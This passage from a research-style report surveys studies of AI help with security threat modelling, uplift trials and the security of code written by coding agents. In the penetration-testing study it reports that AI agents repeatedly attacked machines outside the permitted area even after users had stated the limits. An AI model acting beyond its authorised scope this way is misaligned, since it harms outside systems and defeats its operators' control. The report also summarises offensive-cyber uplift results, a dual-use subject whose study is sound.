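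Easy drafting may also make people less willing to check the results. Shostack taught a course on threat modelling with AI and reports in *LLM Threat Modeling Is Fun* that "no one wanted to stop producing and start evaluating". The chatbot always offered a next step, and each new page felt like progress. This is one teacher's impression, without any counts, but it fits what happened at Thoughtworks, where engineers had to stop work twice on a colleague's AI-built prototype.

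The third view is weakest in assuming that the later stages will keep needing people. Google's agent already does some of the work of running a system. In PentesterLab's *When Code Is Cheap, What Happens to AppSec?* (2026), Louis Nyffenegger asks whether AI could update a program's outside components overnight and repair whatever the updates break. If it could, much of Haleliuk's cost of ownership would disappear. But Nyffenegger also asks how anyone will know that AI-written code is still safe after "one small change", and has no answer yet.

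### Five questions that divide the views

The views overlap, and a person could consistently believe that drafts are easy to produce, that many lack substance and that most of the effort now goes into checking them. But the views lead to different advice for a small clinic. An optimist would tell it to adopt the AI's framework today, Shostack would want someone who knows threat modelling to read it first, and Haleliuk would ask who is going to maintain it. Who is right depends on the answers to five questions.

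1. Do experts approve of the drafts? If they don't, the optimistic view is in trouble at once. If they do, the second view survives, because it predicts that hollow designs will often pass inspection.
2. Does AI lift the untrained? The relevant measure is uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with AI than with the other resources they would have used. Optimists expect a lot of it. Sceptics expect beginners' work to improve while their ability to spot its faults does not.
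3. Does a good draft become a secure system? Optimists think it usually will if the parts are standard. The others expect trouble, either from threats that the draft left out or from the labour of building what it describes.
4. Can checking become cheap too? The third view needs the answer to be no, and SRLabs itself leaves open whether AI could take over validating and patching. For the second view, an AI checker helps only if it notices what the AI author missed.
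5. Who gains more, defenders or attackers? Security knowledge is dual use, which means that it serves both protection and harm. A model that can find a hole in order to close it can also find one to climb through. If attacks get cheaper faster than defences do, the clinic could have a better framework than ever and still be less safe than it was.

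## How experts rate threat models and security requirements written by AI

Experts approve of most AI-written security requirements when they read them as a finished list. AI drafts look weaker when researchers compare them with what experts wrote for the same system, and stronger when they count the known flaws each draft anticipates. These results conflict less than they seem to, because each method leaves out something that another measures.

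### What experts think of a finished list

The most recent expert survey comes from Norway. In *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges*, Takaronis, Kollarou and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to write security requirements for a cyber range, a simulated network on which people practise attacks and defences. Security requirements state what a system must do or prevent to be secure. In April 2026 the researchers put the same request once to each of five models through the models' public web pages. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Sonar wrote 20 requirements each, Kimi K2.5 wrote 14 and Grok 4.1 wrote 10. The researchers merged these 84 by hand into a list of 27. Five security experts with 5 to 20 years of experience then judged every requirement on five criteria, giving 135 judgements per criterion.

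| Criterion | Favourable judgements (of 135) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | 133 | 98.5% |
| Clear | 118 | 87.4% |
| Complete | 115 | 85.2% |
| Feasible | 106 | 78.5% |
| Testable | 60 | 44.4% |

The experts could also reject a requirement outright, and did so only once.

These marks are good, but the researchers had prepared the request thoroughly. They had studied published work on cyber ranges, and they included in the request seven security objectives, the needs of eight groups such as instructors and auditors, and a summary of the planned architecture. One objective was that teams must not interfere with each other's exercises, and all five models proposed isolating the teams. A non-specialist who asks for "security requirements for my booking system" gives the model none of this information, and may not know what to include.

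The experts also saw an edited list. Where several models had proposed the same thing, the researchers kept the most precise or strongest wording, and they split up requirements that mixed several concerns. The ratings therefore apply to the best of five drafts after specialists had edited them, which is more polished than what one person gets from one chatbot.

A more serious limit is that the experts judged one requirement at a time, so their marks could not reflect anything missing from the list. For example, the list had no requirement about availability, meaning that the system keeps working when people need it. Kimi had proposed one, but the researchers dropped it because none of their seven objectives called for it, even though availability is one of the six properties in the STRIDE table. The gap in the final list therefore came from the human preparation.

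Necessity is also an easy test to pass. One of the 27 requirements is that every user and service have only the permissions it needs. No expert would call that unnecessary, and it would suit almost any computer system.

The requirements were weakest on testability, which may be the most important criterion for a beginner. An owner who doesn't know how to test a requirement can't find out whether the finished system meets it. But the researchers may have caused some of this weakness. Each model had suggested ways to verify its requirements, and during the merger the researchers replaced some specific suggestions, such as testing the isolation between teams, with broad ones such as "config review".

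These percentages are hard to judge because the experts did not also rate a list written by people. *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (Perez-Acuna, Martín and Yelmo, 2026) summarises two such comparisons for ordinary software requirements, which reached different conclusions. Hymel and Johnson found that raters considered AI-written requirements at least as complete as those of human experts, while Krishna and colleagues found that AI drafts fell short of expert level.

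### False alarms at a bank

Experts at JPMorgan Chase, who judged individual threats, were harsher. *Auspex* (Crossman, Plummer and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that uses GPT-4 Turbo to turn a system diagram into a threat model within minutes. Eight of the bank's threat modellers volunteered to assess it. Each received the tool's output for a real banking system that they had already modelled by hand.

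The tool produced 246 threats across the eight systems. The experts agreed that 142 of them (58%) were realistic, disagreed that 73 were, and were neutral on the rest. In a separate yes-or-no question, they marked 85 threats (35%) as false positives, meaning threats that were not real or not possible. On average, each system's list had about 31 threats, of which about 11 were false positives. An expert who knows the system can cross these out quickly, but a beginner can't tell which ones they are and might spend money defending against them.

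The failures were unevenly spread. Six of the eight experts found the threats realistic on the whole. The main outlier was a platform that other software runs on, while Crossman and colleagues had designed the tool mainly for single applications. That is a reasonable excuse, but many non-specialists would not know to distinguish between the two.

The experts called 16 threats both realistic and false positives, which suggests that they read the questions differently. They could correct the STRIDE category the tool had given each threat, but made no corrections for seven of the eight systems. Crossman and colleagues take this as a sign that the categories were right, but volunteers who skipped that part of the form would have produced the same result.

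A beginner would probably have done worse than the tool did, because the bank's own threat modellers wrote its prompts to capture how they work, and the bank has not published those prompts in full. But the tool used GPT-4 Turbo, which is now an old model. Nobody has measured whether a newer model would make up for not having the bank's prompts.

Like the Norwegian survey, this one covered only the threats on the list. The experts' own models of the same eight systems could have shown what the tool missed, but Crossman and colleagues did not use them as an answer key because the experts' practices varied too much.

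### How much one draft leaves out

Perez-Acuna and colleagues studied what a single draft misses. They had AI models turn ten controls from ISO/IEC 27002, an international catalogue of security controls, into concrete requirements for one system. They did 24 runs, using different prompts and four families of older models. Experts judged the results, and the answer key contained 72 valid requirements.

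On average, one combination of model and prompt found fewer than half of the 72 valid requirements. All the runs together found every one, but they also produced 111 requirements that the experts considered invalid. The list of 72 appears to have come from the experts' verdicts on the models' output. If so, the pooled runs were bound to find everything on it, and a requirement that no model produced would not count as missed. A single draft may then cover an even smaller share of all valid requirements.

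Perez-Acuna and colleagues then ranked the requirements by how many runs had proposed them. Valid requirements ranked well above invalid ones, because the invalid ones tended to come from only one model or one run. A non-specialist can use a rough version of this method without training by asking several assistants the same question and trusting the answers that recur.

But this method has a drawback, which the Norwegian list illustrates. Nine of its 27 requirements came from one model only. For example, only Gemini's output included rules for storing passwords and keys and for keeping the software patched. The experts objected to almost nothing on the list, so these rules were presumably worth having. Someone who kept only the requirements that several models produced would have discarded them, and they would not have appeared at all if GPT-5.2 had been the only model used.

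### Comparing AI drafts with human ones

Researchers can also look for gaps by comparing an AI's list with one that people have written for the same system. In an early attempt, *Harnessing GPT-4 for generation of cybersecurity GRC policies*, McIntosh, Liu and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write policies against ransomware attacks, in which criminals steal or lock up an organisation's data and demand payment. They compared these with policies from security companies and government agencies, and concluded that GPT-4's could be better in some contexts, particularly when it had tailored prompts.

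The study scored completeness by dividing the number of items that both policies contain by the number that appear in either. If an AI policy had all ten measures from a human policy plus ten more good ones, it would score 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5, while a word-for-word copy of the human policy would score 1. The score therefore measures resemblance to the human policy rather than completeness. Because of this flaw and the age of the model, the study is mainly of historical interest.

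Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools*, made a more careful comparison, using two systems that identify people by biometrics, such as their faces. They compared 56 threat models from six AI tools with four human baselines, set up to represent the work of novices and experts. The AI threats were somewhat similar to the human ones, but the tools performed poorly overall and were especially weak at finding expert-level threats. This is the most discouraging result so far for non-specialists, because expert-level threats are the ones they are least able to add themselves.

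However, a program did the matching by scoring how close two sentences were in meaning. It could miss a match when the AI described the same threat in other terms or at a different level of detail. This scoring also gives no credit for real threats that the people missed. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* reports that, in a test on 24 systems with 745 known threats, the models produced some plausible threats that were not on the list, but their output was less deep and less reliable than expert work.

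Threat lists written by people are themselves an uncertain standard. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) describes STRIDE as prone to missed threats even though it requires effort and expert knowledge, and the student teams' results support this. A tool that does worse than an expert may still produce a better list than a small organisation would write by itself.

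Matching also doesn't measure whether a description would help anyone. Verreydt and colleagues ask that a description name a remedy, give a reason and fit the system. Their examples come from a facial recognition system, which reduces each face to a set of numbers called a feature vector. ChatGPT warned that malware could steal the stored vectors, and advised encrypting them in a protected part of the device. This is useful because it names something worth stealing in this particular system and a way to protect it.

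ChatGPT also warned that attackers might try one feature vector after another until one worked, and advised limiting the number of attempts. Verreydt and colleagues call this "mindlessly repeating common security knowledge". It is standard password advice with "feature vector" in place of "password", though it isn't wrong. Another tool, STRIDE-GPT, listed the logging of all log-in attempts as a threat, although logging is a safeguard. These examples were hand-picked for a workshop talk, so we can't tell from them how much of the output is empty.

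### One model, three scores

The choice of answer key can change a result more than most readers would expect. In *ACSE-Eval*, Munshi, Pathak and colleagues (2025) assembled 100 designs for systems on Amazon's cloud, with threat models by security engineers. This took more than 2,500 hours of expert work. They then measured what share of the experts' threats each AI model identified, using three catalogues of threats.

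Under the same test conditions, GPT-4.1 captured 98.7% of the threats by STRIDE category and 90.0% by the OWASP Top 10, a list of common web security risks. It captured only 49.9% by ATT&CK, a detailed catalogue of attack techniques. STRIDE has six categories, so a model can do well by raising something under each. ATT&CK has hundreds of entries, and the model has to pick the right ones. The same experiment could therefore support a claim that AI finds nearly all threats or that it misses half, depending on which list is used.

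Even when models only sort threats into the six STRIDE categories, their performance is hard to score. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security*, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2025) gave five models six known threats to 5G mobile networks and asked which categories each one belonged to. Average accuracy rose from 63% with a bare request to 71% when the models also had worked examples and internet access. Answering "no" every time would have scored 61%, because six threats and six categories make 36 yes-or-no decisions, and the right answer was "no" in 22 of them.

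The answer key is debatable as well. In one threat, an attacker impersonates the part of the network that phones register with. Every model labeled this spoofing, which is STRIDE's term for impersonation. The key listed only information disclosure, because AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy considered the threat from the phone user's point of view. They acknowledge that their key may not be the only correct one.

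A clearer failing was that the models' answers rarely covered what one attack makes possible next. They identified that eavesdropping gives away information, but almost never that the eavesdropper could use it to impersonate someone or alter messages. A beginner is likely to miss these further attacks too.

*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) reports the same exercise with small open models. The scoring penalises missed categories, wrongly added categories and unusable answers. With one fixed answer per threat, the best model scored about 69%, while answering yes to everything would have scored 56%. Versions with extra training on security or telecoms texts were not reliably better. These models are far smaller than the ones behind the main commercial chatbots, so the result matters mostly to people who want to run a model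 on their own machine and keep the details of their system private.

### Counting known flaws

Adamov and colleagues measured coverage, the share of known flaws that a threat model predicts, to avoid relying on human answer keys. On the practice banking application, their AI tool's best result was 58 of 63 flaws (92.1%), compared with 35 (55.6%) for Microsoft's conventional tool. On a smaller practice application with seven flaws, the AI tool predicted all seven and Microsoft's tool predicted four.

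Part of the gap comes from the banking application's AI customer support assistant, which has ten flaws of its own. Microsoft's tool, which follows conventional rules, missed all ten. The AI tool is still well ahead on the other 53, ordinary flaws, with a score of 48 (91%) against 35 (66%) for Microsoft's.

Reaching 92.1% also took more than one attempt. The tool anticipated 54 flaws with one batch of project documents and 52 with further documents, so the extra material didn't help by itself. Merging the two results brought the total to 58. Similarly, several drafts of the security requirements together contained much more than any one of them.

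Coverage doesn't penalise padding, so a list of 700 threats can score the same as a list of 70. Adamov and colleagues ignore false alarms because a threat with no matching flaw may still describe something that could go wrong in a similar system. A person could validly list any number of such threats, so the researchers had no fair way to decide which ones to penalise. Their tool uses an AI check to delete threats it judges to be invented, but it's unclear how many false alarms remain. At JPMorgan, false alarms made up about a third of the list.

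The coverage figure also depends partly on judgement. An expert decided whether each flaw matched a threat, and accepted a threat that described either the flaw or the condition that makes it exploitable, so a fairly general warning could count. GPT-5's training data may also have included the two applications, since both are public. Adamov and colleagues renamed them to reduce the chance of GPT-5 recognising them, though it might still do so from the design.

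High coverage is compatible with the poor results on expert-level threats. These practice applications are built to teach security testing and contain mostly well-known kinds of mistake. An AI model trained on a lot of text about such mistakes should predict most of them, which is useful because ordinary attackers exploit them too. High coverage is weaker evidence that the model can predict threats arising from how one particular organisation works.

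### Why the results disagree

The age of the models explains a good part of the disagreement. In the cloud study, with the same information and no worked examples, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o captured 66% of threats by STRIDE category, and the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro captured 98%. Given that gain in nine months, the false alarms that GPT-4 Turbo raised at JPMorgan are weak evidence about current models. The measure used matters at least as much, since replacing STRIDE with ATT&CK halved GPT-4.1's score.

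Better models may have improved less on the hardest part of the work. In *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025) gave five models tasks ranging from recalling security facts to designing a secure system. The models did well at recalling facts and identifying known vulnerabilities, but much worse at evaluating an architecture or creating a secure one. This fits both the high coverage of well-known flaws and the weakness on expert-level threats. But the five included small, cheap models such as GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of the largest, so the best models may show a smaller drop.

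There appears to be no published study in which experts judge threat models from late-2026 AI models and from people without knowing which is which. Some of the newest work uses scores from AI raters. *ThreatForest* (2026) presents a tool that drafts attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps an attacker could take. A panel of AI models produced the reported scores, and the paper treats review by human experts as a final check on them. The panel was strict and scored every part of the tool well below 0.75 out of 1. But an AI rater can have the same blind spots as an AI author, as the paper acknowledges.

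The effect of poor input is the hardest to estimate, because hardly anyone has tested it. In the cloud study, adding a description of how the parts connect changed GPT-4.1's scores by about six points at most. Adding one batch of documents raised the number of flaws Adamov and colleagues' tool found from 46 to 54. These effects are modest, but specialists had prepared the material in both cases, so the studies only compare good input with better input. Mollaeefar and colleagues found that the wording of the request accounted for about as much of the difference between tools as the reasoning ability of the underlying models.

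Takaronis and colleagues warn that incomplete input could lead to incomplete requirements, and their own list lacks an availability requirement for this reason. A clinic manager who describes the booking system from memory might forget the old laptop that still holds a copy of the patient records. An AI assistant can't list that laptop as a risk unless it asks about other copies, and these studies did not test whether it would ask.

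## How much AI assistants help people without security training

A model that writes good drafts may still be of little use to a beginner who asks it the wrong things or can't tell which answers to keep, so researchers have to study people using AI to find out how much it helps. Several have done so with tasks related to designing defences, such as detecting intruders, reverse-engineering programs and breaking into networks, but not with design itself. Beginners usually did better with AI, though often not by enough to finish a hard task, and the newest models sometimes do as well or better working alone.

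### A planned study at Purdue

The study closest to the question is *Vision*, a February 2025 proposal by Thorat and Ringenberg of Purdue University to compare security policies written by students and professionals, with and without ChatGPT. Participants would all read about the same invented company and write its vulnerability disclosure policy, which tells outsiders how to report a security flaw and what the company will do about it. They would first write one themselves using ISO 29147, the international standard on the subject, and then have ChatGPT produce another. The researchers would check each policy against the standard. They do not appear to have published any results.

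Even with results, the study would only partly show how much ChatGPT helps people without security training. The students are taking a cybersecurity degree, although most have little or no training in writing policies. They would work in groups of four while the professionals worked alone, which Thorat and Ringenberg admit makes the two hard to compare. Everyone would also write a policy by hand before using ChatGPT, so if the ChatGPT version were better, the reason could be that they had already read the standard and thought the problem through.

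### How researchers measure uplift

A proper uplift study avoids that problem by comparing separate groups. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) describes the usual method, a randomised controlled trial. Researchers randomly assign who may use AI, so that any other differences between the groups are due to chance. The group without AI normally keeps internet access, since that is what people would use in real life. Some trials also include an expert baseline, in which specialists do the same task, to show whether novices who improved are now competent.

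A trial to test whether people without security training can design a credible security framework in an afternoon with AI would need perhaps a few hundred of them. Half would have an AI assistant and half would have only the web. Experts would then grade their threat models, mixed in with some written by professionals.

It is difficult to measure how much AI assistants help people. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run studies of this effect, known as uplift studies. Interviewees said it is hard to keep a control group from using AI because so much everyday software now includes it. Companies also update their models during a study, and participants vary in how well they use them. One interviewee said people often confuse how well users do with AI today with how well they would do after a few more years of practice. The garlic farmer has had some 10,000 AI conversations,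 and so may be closer to that more practiced user than to today's typical beginner.

Some people use "uplift" more loosely. Anthropic (2026) judges uplift from individual cases in which attackers misused Claude, by the speed, scale and depth that AI added to the harm. This helps us understand real attacks, but there is no control group, so someone has to guess what the attackers would have managed without AI.

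AI companies have published few controlled trials of how much AI assistants help people. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven companies and credits only Anthropic with one. That trial was about biological weapons and had groups of 8 to 10 people. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a cybersecurity trial since. The best evidence on security comes from universities and from RAND, an American research institute.

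### Spotting intruders and taking programs apart

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked 24 people to look at records of network traffic and decide whether each one showed an intrusion. The participants missed fewer intrusions when they could consult GPT-4.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. All 24 participants were studying or researching cybersecurity, though none worked as an analyst. Each person judged two records alone and then two with GPT-4, always in that order, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The researchers also told GPT-4 to treat every event as malicious unless there was convincing proof that it wasn't. An assistant with that instruction would reduce missed intrusions even if it couldn't tell an attack from normal traffic.

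Their other experiment tested people closer to ordinary users. The 34 participants, including administrators and humanities graduates, sorted six e-mails into genuine ones and phishing, which means messages meant to trick people into giving away passwords or money. Participants again did half the task with AI and half without, but this time the researchers randomized the order. With help from a small AI model, participants mistook fewer genuine e-mails for phishing.

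*Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Defenders need this skill to analyse malicious software. In the study, 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on two programs and could use AI on one, chosen at random. AI raised the novices' rate of comprehension by about 98%, which brought them level with the experts, but the experts gained little from it.

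That rate is a score for understanding divided by the time taken, so part of the gain may be speed. AI was most helpful with well-known algorithms, which people could identify up to 2.4 times faster. It was less reliable on large or unfamiliar code, and its errors sometimes made experts worse at finding vulnerabilities. If the same is true of design, a beginner can expect good help with the standard parts of a system and worse help with the parts specific to it. But these novices had all used AI for reverse engineering before, and some had taken courses in malware analysis, so they knew far more than a typical clinic manager.

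In *Humans vs. Machines* (October 2026), Doria, De Rosa and colleagues gave the same two programs to nine AI models working alone. The three best were GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3. The researchers ruled out any of these three being more than a point worse than the top human analysts on a seven-point scale. It is therefore no longer obvious what a novice would add on a task of this size. Both programs were compact exercises, however, and large real programs can exceed the amount of text a model can hold at once.

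### Breaking into networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run the largest randomised trial in this area, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people, half of whom could use leading chatbots, attempted three chains of attack steps. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants, but most of the trial's estimates for whole chains were not statistically significant.

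Novices gained most on the opening questions of each chain. Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some basic skills and the motivation to continue. Similarly, *Script Kiddie Uplift* reports that in 101 attempts at simple attacks by 38 novices, those who had code from an AI got nearly one step further on average.

These findings went out of date within months. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with instructions that contained no meaningful security knowledge. The human participants had eight hours and a chatbot. The novices often couldn't carry out the steps the chatbot suggested, whereas an agent like Claude Code carries out the steps itself.

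This suggests that older trials underestimate what a beginner can now get done. But the targets in these challenges had no active defences, and each contained a hidden piece of text that proved the attack had worked, so an agent could keep trying until it found the text. Someone designing a defence gets no such signal, so the improvement may not carry over to design.

It is also unclear whether AI helps beginners more than experts. Two articles cover the same hacking contest between 120 teams with AI and 958 without. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports the largest advantage among lower-ranked teams, while IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports weaker outcomes for less-skilled teams. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so either pattern could reflect the kind of team that entered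 with it.

The most detailed comparison is a November 2026 study of penetration testing, attacking a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 40 people into pairs with similar experience and randomly gave one person in each pair Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, while the other had no AI. Everyone attacked an identical network for eight hours, and experts scored each weakness the participants found by its severity. The researchers also let the AI attack the network by itself.

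| | 20 people with AI | 20 people without AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 | 76 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 | 22 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 | No |
| Attacked something outside the permitted area | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 | Yes |

The person with AI scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The AI alone scored higher than the average person using it, but it never got past the outer part of the network, while most of the assisted testers did. Human direction therefore made a difference that the score doesn't reflect.

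Skill still mattered. The highest individual score, 158, came from someone without AI. The testers without AI also found 16 weaknesses that none of the AI users found, 11 of them serious. Yu and colleagues observed that people using the same AI tended to follow similar paths of attack, which may be why they overlooked the same things.

### Computer tasks and laboratory tasks

Two biology trials help show where uplift might be large and where it might be small. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices worked on difficult problems at a computer. Accuracy was about 5% for people with only the internet and just over 17% for people with AI, which is a large improvement but still a low score. The paper's headline figure, that people with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, is a ratio of odds. Only ten people answered the written questions,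 so the exact figure is less certain than the trial's size suggests.

Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four tests both groups took, although the experts worked without AI and had at most half an hour per question. The models often scored even higher on their own, so novices were often not getting the most out of them. On one test, the best model alone scored 49%, while novices with AI scored 25%.

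AI made no significant difference on one long task, and the researchers suspect this is because they had given every participant the most relevant published paper. The task had other problems, including a missing part of the instructions, so this is only weak evidence. But if they are right, AI may add less for people who already have a good guide, and security has plenty of good public guides. AI may help mainly by finding the right one and applying it.

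*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks, 77 with AI and 76 with only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The difference is not significant, and with so few successes the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit. People with AI got further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while the internet-only group increasingly believed that it would have helped them.

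Designing a defence on paper looks a lot like the computer-based trial, since the work is reading and writing and much of the knowledge it needs is public. This suggests that AI would improve a beginner's draft a good deal, and that a beginner who overruled the AI would make the draft worse about as often as better. The comparison is imperfect because a threat model, unlike those biology questions, can't be checked against a complete answer key.

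Putting a defence into operation is like the laboratory trial in that it takes many steps in the right order and depends on equipment and people that the AI can't see. But much of the work is done in software, and RAND's second test showed that a coding agent can carry out software steps itself. The laboratory result therefore probably understates how much AI helps with installing and configuring programs. It is a better guide to jobs like persuading six receptionists to stop sharing one password. Both trials used models from 2025, and nobody knows what the results would be with current ones.

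### What a beginner still has to supply

In all the security studies above, the researchers chose the e-mails, programs and network that participants examined. The Purdue researchers would likewise give everyone a written description of the company. A clinic manager has to work out what needs protecting. The manager knows more about the clinic than any consultant or AI model does, including who has keys to the office and which supplier can log in from outside, but lacks a sense of which facts matter to an attacker.

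Beginners also need to doubt answers that sound right. Tariq and colleagues found that people accepted an AI's suggestion more readily when it sounded confident, whether or not it was correct. In the computer-based biology trial, novices who said they were 100% sure were right about 45% of the time with AI and about 35% without it, so AI reduced overconfidence but left a lot of it. Using AI may also make people think less hard. Anthropic notes research in which people using AI became less engaged with their work and put less effort into it.

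Telling beginners to be more sceptical may not help. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher, because the AI was usually better than they were. To be usefully sceptical, a beginner would have to know which answers to doubt, and that takes much of the knowledge they lack. Yu and colleagues surveyed penetration testers who use AI, and about three quarters said they check its output substantially before building on it. They can often do so by trying the attack, but a beginner has no similar way to check for a threat the AI never mentioned.

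A guided security check may help people without security training. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes ten people with no background in computing who went through such a check of OpenClaw, the agent that the farmer's gate was meant to protect. They said they had previously thought they understood the risks fairly well, but no longer felt able to claim complete understanding. That is a good result, though the study had no control group. The check was less helpful for fixing problems in at least one case, where a participant found the repair instructions confusing and completed only some of them.

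Keeping an AI agent within set limits is also difficult. Yu and colleagues recorded 505 attempts by people using AI to attack machines outside the permitted area, and 8 by people without it. Four people made 87% of the 505 attempts, but 11 others also went outside the area at least once. All 20 people using AI had told it at the start which machines it was allowed to attack. More than a fifth of their later interventions were to restrict or stop the AI, so stating the limits once was not enough. A beginner using an agent to change settings on a clinic's network might not notice if it started changing someone else's system.

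Deciding to stop work on a design means accepting the threats that remain. An AI can estimate how likely a threat is, but only the owner can say how much loss the clinic could survive. The owner, even without security training, is entitled to make that decision and may be the best person to make it.

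## Whether a good design on paper becomes a secure system

Suppose a clinic manager's framework for an online booking system requires that patients see only their own appointments. Experts would approve of that requirement, but it protects patients only once the builder has added a check to every page, export and search box that can show an appointment. If the builder forgets one search box, patients can use it to see each other's appointments.

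A non-specialist will probably have a coding agent build the system. When nobody mentions security, agents mostly write code that works but can be attacked. Giving them security requirements makes the code much more secure, although it then sometimes fails functional tests.

### Working code with the flaw left in

In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) measured what agents do when nobody mentions security. For each of 150 flaws in real software, they removed the faulty code and asked an agent to write that part from scratch. They did this at three sizes (a function or two, the whole file, or a large part of the project), which made 450 tasks in seven programming languages.

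The agent received a detailed description of what the code should do, which didn't mention security. It could build and run the project but had no internet access. When it finished, the researchers ran two sets of tests it had never seen. One set checked that the software worked, and the other attacked it through the original flaw. They later repeated the experiment with four of the six agents, adding one sentence that asked for secure code.

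| Agent | Working code | Working and secure | Working and secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | no run |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | no run |

In 297 of the 450 tasks, Claude Fable 5 wrote code that worked but had the flaw. An owner who tried the software would have noticed nothing wrong. Claude avoided the same flaw at all three sizes in only 12% of cases, so success on one task was poor evidence of success on a similar one.

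These figures look far worse than those of Ong and Vikati, whose agents passed more than 90% of exploit tests when they built on FastAPI. Part of the difference is that Ong and Vikati counted individual tests, whereas Wu and colleagues call a task secure only if the code passes every security test for it. Wu and colleagues also favoured hard cases, such as flaws in large projects that required changes to several files.

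There is no human score for comparison, because the original developers got every one of these places wrong. An AI also drafted the task descriptions from the vulnerable versions. Experts then removed wording that pushed towards the faulty design, but they may have missed some. So the 25.1% means that a good agent usually goes wrong where real developers did, not that attackers can break into three quarters of AI-written programs. Models released since then may do better.

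The amount of code an agent had to write made no consistent difference to how often the result was both working and secure. GPT-5.6-Sol succeeded in 20.0% of the smallest tasks and 30.7% of the largest, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate fell from 22.7% to 16.0%.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

The agents did best on memory safety, which means preventing a program from reading or writing outside the space set aside for its data. Across all six agents, 34.3% of attempts at these tasks produced code that both worked and was secure. The defence is usually a check in the same few lines of code as the read or write, and careful programmers include it out of habit.

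They avoided information exposure (revealing data to someone who shouldn't have it) in only 0.7% of cases and server-side request forgery (tricking a server into fetching something for the attacker) in only 2.4%.

One of the forgery tasks shows why. The software, LocalAI, runs AI models on its owner's machine and fetches files from addresses that users supply. The task description explained how to fetch these files, including files on the server itself. All six agents wrote code that would read any file on the server, even the one that lists the system's user accounts. The fix in the real software was a single check that the file was inside the folder meant for models.

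The agents could presumably have written that check, but the code doesn't show which files a stranger may read. Somebody has to decide that, based on who will use the software and what they shouldn't see. A clinic has many rules like this. For example, receptionists may need patients' phone numbers but not their diagnoses, and no agent can work that out from a request for a page that shows patient details.

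In another task, the agents had to write code that runs a system command containing text supplied by users. Four of the six passed the text in a form that prevents it from adding a second command, and Claude Fable 5 explained this in a comment without being asked. So the agents know a good deal about security, and they tend to apply it when the danger is visible in the code they are writing.

Their own testing has the same limit. Kimi K3 wrote 33 checks for a feature that imports settings from a file, and caught a mistake in how its code handled damaged files. But it never tried a malicious file, and all four of the researchers' attacks succeeded.

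### Telling the agent what is required

The reminder in the table asked agents to make the code secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. It raised the share of working and secure code by 15 to 22 percentage points for three of the four agents and barely changed how often the code worked. That is a large gain from one sentence that any beginner could write. But most of the code was still insecure, and the scores for information exposure and request forgery stayed near the bottom. A general reminder gets an agent to apply the security knowledge it already has, but it doesn't specify which files are private.

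Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, went further and gave agents specific requirements. Farinha connected Claude to a tool that takes a description of the task and returns the matching requirements from a security manual before Claude writes any code. The tool has no access to the tests and supplies no code.

On 59 short Python tasks, the share that passed every security test rose from 44.1% to 78.0%. The share of individual tests passed rose from 77.4% to 93.0%, so the same code can look fairly safe or quite unsafe depending on the measure. An AI model judged these results, so they are less certain than results from real attacks.

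Farinha also had Claude build 28 small web applications and attacked them using working exploits. Without the requirements, 17 of the 26 working applications (65%) withstood every attack. With the requirements, 18 of the 21 working applications (86%) did. When the prompt listed the weaknesses that the tests would check, which no real owner could know in advance, 85% of the working applications were secure. With so few applications, the improvement from 65% to 86% could be chance.

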